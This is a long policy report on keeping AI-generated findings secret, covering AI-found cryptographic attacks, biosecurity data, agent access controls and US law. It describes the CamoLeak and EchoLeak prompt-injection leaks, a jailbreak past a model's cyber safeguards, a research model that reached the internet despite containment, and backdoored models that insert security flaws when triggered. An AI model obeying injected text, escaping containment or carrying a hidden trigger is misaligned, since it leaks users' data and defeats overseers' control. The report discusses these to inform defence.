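Anthropic followed a similar procedure for HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no one had to install a fix.

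The AES attack showed that the procedure is harder to follow when a result is slow to check. The attack works on a weakened version of the cipher, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack. Mythos Preview developed it in a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and Anthropic estimated that its staff spent several hundred hours in total learning the field, checking the claim and preparing the paper. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

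Anthropic says that models already find software bugs faster than people can sort, verify and repair them. Suppose that a model reports 1,000 real flaws in one widely used program, and that each takes two working days to check and fix:

1,000 × 2 = 2,000 working days

A team of five would need 400 working days, or about a year and a half, but Project Zero's usual disclosure deadline is three months. Many important programs have fewer than five maintainers, and some of the reports would be false alarms, which also take time to rule out.

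If the finder waits to publish, the backlog of unrepaired flaws itself becomes an information hazard, since anyone who steals it gets hundreds of ways to break into systems. Publishing on schedule makes them available to everyone. The finder can ease the problem by checking reports before sending them, starting with the most serious, and including a suggested repair. AI can help with all of this, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust a change to their code. Each repair also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new versions, so people who update late become easier targets.

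### The lattice results that Anthropic published

Most of the internet relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, both of which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore standardised "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Anthropic shared a set of results about lattices with several outside experts on 16 November 2026, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group released that assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published four papers.

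The most prominent result is an attack on some lattices with extra structure, the kind that NIST's standards use. It needs a quantum computer, and its cost grows unusually slowly as the problem gets bigger. The mathematical term is quasi-polynomial. As a simplified illustration, compare an ordinary exponential attack that takes 2^*n* steps with one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, where *n* measures the size of the problem:

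| | *n* = 256 | *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential attack | 2^256 steps | 2^512 steps |
| Quasi-polynomial attack | 2^64 steps | 2^81 steps |

The real attack would take far more computation than the second row indicates. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, which makes the attack much harder to run. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Earlier attacks need much less computation than this one and were already far beyond anyone's reach.

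Other results were reassuring. Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer, and some of its findings strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. Otto (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind the two standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

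Publication was fairly easy to justify in this case. The review group expects others to improve the attack soon, and publishing may speed that up, but it also gives designers time to respond. The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can support, and build systems that let them replace one method quickly. It also urged AI labs to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a system with no published attacks is strong or whether nobody has tested it with a good model.

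### The weaknesses that nobody has published

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed other findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA advised the owners of national security systems, which include classified networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

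Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported a faster switch in their own statement. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that the NSA had not specified which systems were affected or what had been discovered. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed finding and saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

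Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published the fullest official account on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, although many people had confused the two.

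| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Some structured-lattice problems, including the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now |
| Risk to NIST's post-quantum standards | No practical attack | None, according to the two companies |
| Who heard before the public | Several outside cryptographers | The US government and at least one other company, Cloudflare |
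| What the public knows | The full papers | That the weaknesses exist, and that post-quantum encryption avoids them |
| What the finders have withheld | Nothing that they have announced | The affected systems, the methods and the exact dates of discovery |

It is unclear how long the government had known. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had gone on since the summer. It said Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. It also said the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), but the request could have come from another part of the government.

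The NSA's warning itself revealed part of the secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had published guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had compared the guidance with the agency's standing advice. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. No official has confirmed his conclusions.

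An attacker could have drawn the same conclusion, and AI may make such a hint more useful than it used to be. Claude initially gave up on AES because it believed nobody could improve the attacks. Someone who wants a model to search for weaknesses in today's encryption can now truthfully tell it that two companies have found some.

Defenders had to choose between conflicting guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories. On 4 December, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian collected these reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He argued that silence was leading to panic, and that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.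 He pointed out that NIST's statement named no algorithms and seemed to cover only the published research. The companies' statement the next day partly answered his complaint by saying that the new standards were safe, but it still did not name the weak systems.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own spying. Only people with access to classified information could answer. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the procedure biased towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

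Coordinated disclosure does not work well for attacks on encryption. Patching a software flaw stops later attacks on it, but a new encryption method does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Keeping the attack secret may protect those recordings for a while, and switching sooner leaves fewer of them. The switch also takes much longer than 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the problem is and have plenty of engineers, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

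### How biology handles hazardous data

Biologists have argued about similar cases for longer. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board wanted only the scientists and health officials who needed the details to get them, but there was no workable system for sharing them that way. In 2012 the board accepted revised versions, and both papers were published with their methods included.

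Such systems have since begun to appear. Microsoft scientists and their collaborators found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise them. The team told the software's makers and helped them improve it before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. After the improvements, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The scientists left their most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, which checks who is asking and why before granting one of several levels of access. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that some details may never become public.

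Training data can be dangerous to publish even when no human reader would find it useful, because a model can learn a dangerous ability from it. In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data should have security levels similar to those for laboratories. Most data would stay open. The strictest levels would apply to a small share, such as measurements of how particular mutations help a dangerous virus spread. Approved researchers would work with this data on secure computers.

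Withholding data can weaken a model's dangerous abilities, but not always permanently. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect humans, which they could do because the sequences were public. Withholding data is therefore more promising for new measurements than for data that thousands of people already have.

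A developer could grade access to its test results in the same way. Anyone could read the conclusions, vetted researchers could also see the methods, and dangerous answers would be available only on the developer's premises. Biologists have an advantage over AI developers, though, because they usually know beforehand which viruses are dangerous. Nobody had labelled the mathematics behind elliptic curves hazardous, and a model testing thousands of ideas may produce a dangerous one overnight.

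### Do defenders need the details?

The usual arguments for publishing are that defenders cannot fix problems they do not know about, and that others will soon find them anyway. In August 2026, AI companies signed an open letter urging organisations to use the "defenders' window", the period when AI can help them repair old weaknesses before attacks grow (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own experience supports this, since the two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though they have not said whether these were the same ones.

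But defenders and attackers often need different details. Someone running a bank's computers needs to know which encryption to replace, what to replace it with and how soon, while an attacker needs the method of attack. Withholding the method in December did little harm to most defenders, although independent cryptographers cannot check the claim without it. Withholding the names of the affected systems is harder to justify, because an organisation that cannot replace everything at once has to know where to start, and because Valsorda had published a plausible guess at the names on the first day.

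Whether others would soon find the same thing depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hostile group has a 5% chance each month of making the discovery on its own. The chance that it has done so is then:

- after 12 months: 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%
- after 36 months: 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%

On these figures, a year of secrecy would be well worth having if most important systems switched within that year, but would achieve much less if the switch took three years. Better models or any hint about where to look would raise the monthly chance of discovery.

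The finder also has to be able to keep the secret. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work on encryption. Upload limits would hardly slow the theft of a few pages of mathematics, just as they would hardly slow the theft of training methods. The two companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. If a state got the method anyway, it could use the method secretly while defenders still thought they had time.

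Lasting secrecy makes the most sense for a working pathogen recipe. Software makers can repair a flaw and websites can change their encryption, but nobody can vaccinate the world in 90 days. Very few defenders need the recipe to prepare, and the few vaccine researchers who do could apply for access, as they would for the most sensitive biological data.

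## What changes when AI systems themselves handle the secrets?

When a vaccine researcher applies to see a dangerous recipe, somebody can check the researcher's name, employer and reason. Inside an AI developer, however, the reader of a sensitive file is now often an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents write much of the leading developers' code and run many of their experiments, so they have to read training methods and test results that the developers keep from most of their own staff.

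### Access rules that assume a person

Companies usually grant access by role, but the same agent may fix a billing fault and then adjust a training run. The developer could give the agent its own account with access to everything it might need, but the agent could then answer a question with material that the person asking isn't allowed to see. RAND's imaginary Dr Chen, for example, was meant to get only a summary of the training recipe, but an assistant that reads every team's files might paste the whole recipe into its answer. Since 1988, computer scientists have called this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of a user who has less.

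Alternatively, the agent could have the same permissions as whoever is using it. This is safer, but it still gives the agent far more access than one task requires. An employee with permission to open 10,000 files may look at 20 of them in a day, whereas an agent could search them all in minutes. Many companies also have files that are open to everyone only because nobody set the permissions properly. These mistakes used to matter less because few people knew where to find the files.

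Other rules depend on human motives. An agent cannot fear a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and it has no foreign contacts to report. But agents are easier to manage in two respects. They don't socialize with people from rival laboratories, and the developer can delete what an agent has read at the end of a task, whereas it cannot make a departing researcher forget a training method.

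### What RAND recommends for AI tools

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include leaks through coding assistants among their 44 attack routes. They say these leaks can be accidental, or can happen when an attacker who has gained access to an internal model uses it to learn things that would otherwise require higher-level access. Security staff at frontier developers told them this was a growing concern. The table shows the measures most directly relevant to AI tools at each insight security level.

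| Level | Measure | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Keep experimental models and test interfaces off the public internet, or behind strong login controls | Strangers finding and questioning an unreleased model |
| ISL2 | Review any use of sensitive insights as training data, and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary | A public model repeating internal documents |
| ISL2 | Remove internal details from public models' outputs, error messages and accompanying data | Customers learning how a model works from its interface |
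| ISL3 | Label files, let the operating system restrict which programs can read or change them, and monitor transfers between compartments | A program copying restricted files to an open folder |
| ISL4 | Track copies and extracts of sensitive files automatically | A restricted file losing its label when someone reuses part of it |
| ISL4 | Ban coding assistants that send sensitive work to an outside company | The assistant's provider, or someone who breaks into it, reading the code |

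ISL5 adds no measure specifically for AI tools, but its compartments have no digital connection to one another, so each would presumably need its own AI assistant.

Surprisingly, the ban on outside assistants applies only above ISL3. A developer could meet ISL3 while its engineers sent some sensitive code to another company's model, although other ISL3 rules would limit what they could send. Under the ban, a frontier developer can use its own model, but a smaller company may have to accept a weaker assistant that it can run on its own machines.

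Agents did much less of the work when RAND held its workshop in May 2025. The measures mostly suit an assistant that suggests code to a person, and are less complete for thousands of agents that read one another's results and start new experiments without being asked.

### Making permissions follow a document

A company can let an assistant use internal documents without giving every user access to all of them. The text that a model has in front of it while it works is called its context. Software outside the model can control what enters the context and what happens to the answer:

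1. Dr Chen asks a question, and the assistant searches the company's files under her identity.
2. The search system removes every document that she may not open, before the model reads anything.
3. The remaining passages enter the context with their sensitivity labels attached.
4. The software gives the answer the strictest label of any passage in the context, and limits where she can save or send it.
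5. The software deletes the context when the task ends.

The second step matters most because models do not reliably follow instructions to withhold documents they have read. The system also has to check current permissions, since a search index built last week may still show a document to someone who lost access yesterday.

Labels cause trouble when an agent reads a lot. Suppose that 2% of a company's documents are restricted, and that an agent reads 100 documents chosen at random. The chance that at least one is restricted is:

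1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%

Nearly everything the agent writes would then carry the restricted label, even if the sensitive document had no effect on the result. Someone would have to review the work before other teams could use it, much as authorised researchers write summaries for other compartments at ISL3. If the reviews take too long, employees will be tempted to label too little. Splitting work into smaller tasks helps, because an agent that starts each task with an empty context collects fewer labels.

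### Why this is harder once the content is in the weights

Training a model on internal documents can make it much more useful to staff, because it learns the company's own methods and code. But training spreads each document's effect over billions of numbers, with no labels to show which document affected which numbers, so the software cannot remove a document's influence when someone without access to it asks a question. Since models can memorise parts of their training data, the cautious rule is to let people use the model only if they are allowed to read everything it was trained on.

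That rule soon becomes impractical. If a model was trained on data from ten compartments, only someone with access to all ten could use it. At ISL5, no one may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, so no one could use a model trained on two of them.

A document is also hard to withdraw once a model has been trained on it. Deleting a file from a search system takes effect almost immediately, but removing its influence from a model may require retraining the model from an earlier version. Researchers have developed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these have removed the information.

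The developer could use low-rank adaptation to train a small add-on for each compartment, leaving the shared model unchanged. Software would load only the add-ons that match a user's permissions. But the add-ons would be much easier to steal than the full model. An add-on 0.4% the size of a 64-gigabyte model would take up about 256 megabytes, which a thief could copy in 34 minutes at 1 megabit per second. For most secrets, it is probably better to keep the documents in a searchable store and let the model read them when needed.

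### The work logs of agents

Before agents did much of the research, a training method's history was scattered across code, notes and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already warned that chat logs, shared documents and abandoned code can accumulate sensitive know-how.

An agent's log may hold in one place the request, the files the agent opened, each experiment it ran, the results, and the reasoning that led to the next experiment. Someone who stole the log would get both the method and a record of the failed attempts.

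These logs are also fairly small. If 1,000 agents each wrote a million tokens a day, at four bytes per token, they would produce 4 gigabytes of text a day. Copying one day's text at 1 megabit per second takes about nine hours. An upload limit low enough to protect the weights would therefore let a thief copy the logs faster than the agents wrote them.

Deleting the logs quickly would reduce this risk, but the developer needs them to find out what its agents have done. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. A system that monitors every agent may have access to every team's secrets, and so may the staff who investigate its alerts.

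An agent's log should be labeled at least as sensitive as the most sensitive file the agent opened. The developer could store logs separately for each compartment, run the automatic monitor within each compartment, and send investigators only the alerts and the passages they need. It could delete the full text after a set period and keep a shorter record of which files each agent opened and when. That record would be enough for many investigations without revealing how a training method works, though some investigations would still need the deleted text.

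### Leaks through hostile text

An assistant may also give company data to someone who has no account. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a comment on some code, and the model may follow them as though its user had written them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 case called CamoLeak. A researcher at the security company Legit Security showed that hostile text could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, reveal source code, passwords and a description of an unpatched software flaw from a victim's private repositories. The assistant had permission to read the files because the victim did, so checking the user's permissions would not have prevented the leak. GitHub responded by stopping the chat from displaying images,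 which the attack had used to get the data out.

Researchers at another company, Aim Security, reported a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot the same year and called it EchoLeak. The hostile text arrived in an ordinary email, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

These cases involved three conditions that Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant could read private data, it read text from strangers, and it could send information out. A developer can often remove one of the three for a given task. An agent that works on the training recipe, for example, may not need to read email. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions also helps, but relying on this alone is unwise because an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Removing a connection is more dependable, although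 GitHub's users lost a feature when it did this.

### OpenAI's containment rules

OpenAI removed internet access from its frontier model training in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents. Campbell (2026) reported the decision on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On 18 November, the company set out its wider rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models in research, in use by staff and in use by customers.

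Models now have no live internet access during frontier training. This removes the most direct way for a model to send code or data to an outside server, whether through a fault in the model or on an attacker's instructions. It also keeps new hostile text from reaching the model over the web, though copies of web pages inside the training environment could still contain some. The developer presumably has to check the software and documents that its agents need and then bring them in.

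At OpenAI, a model also has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review matters for confidentiality because wider internal use may give a new model access to the company's code, messages and plans. After that, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring.

EconoTimes reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

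If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a research job to halt, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. How much protection this gives depends on the speed of the connection and on what is leaving:

| Connection speed | Data that could leave in 35 seconds | Roughly equivalent to |
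|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 4.4 megabytes | 1,500 pages of plain text |
| 10 gigabits per second | 44 gigabytes | Two-thirds of a model with 32 billion weights |

Stopping within thirty-five seconds is therefore fast enough to protect a large weight file behind an upload limit, but not a short training recipe. That time is counted from the order to halt, so it excludes the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

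### Should a model count as an insider?

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a broader principle for companies that use AI: "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*, 2026). He compared models to powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence without being malicious.

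*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) describes what this would involve. A company would establish each model's identity, limit its privileges and log its activity, as it already does for powerful employees. The controls on what a model can reach would sit outside the model, and a model would not be allowed to check its own work. Every meaningful action would leave a record that people can read and nobody can secretly alter. The advice suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing identity and access, but it also agrees with what the Copilot leaks showed.

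The comparison with insiders has limits. Thousands of copies of one model can work at once, so a weakness in the model could affect all of them, whereas bribing one engineer does not compromise the others. A developer can also test a model far more often than it can interview an employee, but good test results do not rule out a hidden trigger. In research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, Anthropic deliberately trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

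Nadella also calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable", although he accepts that it is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. Transparent reasoning conflicts with the developers' main defence against distillation, which is to hide or summarise the reasoning. A developer that runs its own model can read the full trace, but a customer that gives the same model access to the customer's secrets may have to judge the model's conduct from a summary.

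## Which laws cover this information, and what do they miss?

Developers can mostly decide how well to protect their information, because few laws set a minimum standard. OpenAI wrote its own containment rules, and Nadella's advice to treat models as insiders is not binding. The laws that do apply mainly restrict or punish people who take, send or publish information, and legislators wrote them with customer lists, weapons parts and bomb designs in mind. They cover model weights fairly well and training methods less well. A dangerous answer from a safety test may fall outside nearly all of them.

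### Trade secret law

Trade secret law covers more kinds of AI information than any other legal tool. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the theft of almost any business, scientific or technical information that is valuable because it is secret, if the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union adopted similar rules the same year. An older US law makes such theft a crime, and prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding.

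The "reasonable measures" standard is easy to meet. Courts often accept confidentiality agreements, passwords and access limits, so a developer at roughly ISL2 could probably win a lawsuit over a method that a state could easily steal. A developer that protects nothing loses the right to sue under this law but does not break it.

The law also acts mostly after information has been stolen or leaked. A judge can forbid a competitor from using a stolen method, award damages and, in extreme cases, have officers seize the copies before the thief hears of the lawsuit. These remedies achieve little if the copies are in another country. Someone who downloads leaked weights with no reason to suspect a theft is generally not liable, and once enough people have the information, it no longer qualifies as a trade secret.

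US law expressly permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. Competitors may therefore use any idea they can work out from a product, such as having a model reason before it answers.

Distillation lies somewhere between reverse engineering and theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese distillation campaigns as violations of American companies' terms of use in their September advisory, but none of the immediate steps they recommend involves going to court.

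A developer might still have a trade secret claim, because under the US statute misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret, and many distillers used false identities. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue the same about millions of answers. But the quotes came directly from the database, while a model's answers reveal its weights and training only indirectly, so a court might not accept that argument.

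### Export controls on model weights

The owner of a trade secret may give it away, but export controls can stop the owner from sending it abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied them to model weights for the first time. BIS created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. The main run of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model therefore took about:

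6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 10^24 operations

That is a hundredth of the threshold, so the rule would have applied only to much larger models. The new category did not cover training methods, datasets or test results.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not gone through the process of repealing it, although several legal commentators had treated it as gone. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

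BIS has since formally repealed the rule, according to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The repeal appears to be part of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close a gap in the controls on chips and servers. BIS therefore restricts the means of training a model, but no longer the resulting weights. More general rules on what companies may send to embargoed countries or blacklisted firms can still apply to unpublished weights.

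### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

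The order followed a report of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The government considered the jailbreak serious. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but had never sent one this broad. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in named countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

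Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign staff.
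- Some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the objection to the third reading. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the access releases the technology. A customer sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the version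 of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

That reading of the regulations is reasonable, but the comparison with object code probably understates the risk, because distillation is now routine. A student model gets only some of the teacher's abilities, though, and Congress is better placed than Commerce to decide whether that partial transfer should count as an export.

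The dispute ended without a ruling on the question. About two weeks after the order, Commerce let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Tech Policy Press reported. Commerce later lifted the controls but kept the right to reimpose them, and the law firm Spencer Fane points out that Commerce set no criteria for doing so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for using export law for a purpose it was not designed for, instead of creating a new power to regulate AI.

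The order also did not address foreign models. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Export controls also offer little protection against theft, because they limit what a developer may send, and spies take information without applying for a licence.

### What the government can classify

Classification can protect information that could harm a whole country, but in the United States it mostly covers the government's own information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it. The official must also be able to describe how disclosure would threaten national security. The order excludes basic scientific research with no clear connection to national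 security.

A developer's weights and training methods normally do not meet the ownership condition, however dangerous they are. Officials may be able to classify the results when a government laboratory tests a model's knowledge of pathogens, but they usually cannot when the company runs nearly the same test for itself. Contracts can let the government classify more, for example if it pays for a model and specifies that the work is classified. The government can also ask developers not to disclose what they find, as it may have done with the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

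*Rethinking “Formerly Restricted Data”* (Aftergood, 2010) explains that information about nuclear weapons is secret under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, while most other official secrets depend on an executive order. The Act's category of "restricted data" includes everything about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. Such information is "born secret", meaning that no official has to stamp the document first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the category applies even to academic research.

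A model answering a question could create restricted data on a company's servers and show it to staff with no security clearance. Whether the model's weights would then be restricted too may depend on how easily people can get at the information. Princeton CITP, which raised the possibility that weights could be born secret, adds that they might not be if the developer's safeguards could stop the model from revealing the information.

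The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to defence agencies. If an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, usually for a year at a time. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device, and the government withdrew the order after protests.

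This law has little effect on frontier developers. A patent requires them to publish the invention, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret does not apply for one. People also don't generally patent weights or attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

### Should some AI research be born secret?

Some people have suggested a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act. Its appeal is that it would cover dangerous research wherever it happened, including at a company that did not want to protect it. Mark and Scher compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science and chips to fissile material. They consider such a law sound policy if Congress can write it to survive in court.

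Scientific secrecy seems to have worked in at least one case. In 1940, before the United States entered World War II, physicists working there withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. The physicists withheld the result voluntarily, so the case supports keeping some results secret more than it supports a law requiring secrecy.

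Free speech is the main legal objection. American courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under one justice's standard, which Mark and Scher apply to AI, a court can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A training method would rarely meet that standard, because any harm would depend on who later used it, on what model and for what purpose.

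In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing born-secret information in an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge reasoned that the right to free speech would not survive a nuclear war. About six months after the ruling, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

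Both sides can cite the case. It shows that a judge may accept a restraint when the danger is concrete and enormous, but also that a court order is of limited use once outsiders can assemble the secret themselves, as Valsorda tried to do with the NSA's encryption guidance in December 2026.

Free speech law may also limit the government's power to restrict the information that is hardest to keep secret. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas, although the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms but not weights. The government would then have more freedom to restrict weights, which developers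 can already guard with upload limits and isolated machines, than methods, which leak through conversation. This is uncertain because the Bernstein ruling binds no other court and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Congress would also have to pass a new law before an agency could classify private AI research, because no existing law allows it. The agency would then need to update its definitions as the field changed. Mark and Scher describe a process that can include 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. These steps total 240 days, not counting drafting, while some insights lose their value within weeks. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from these steps, which would make it faster but give outsiders less chance to spot a bad rule.

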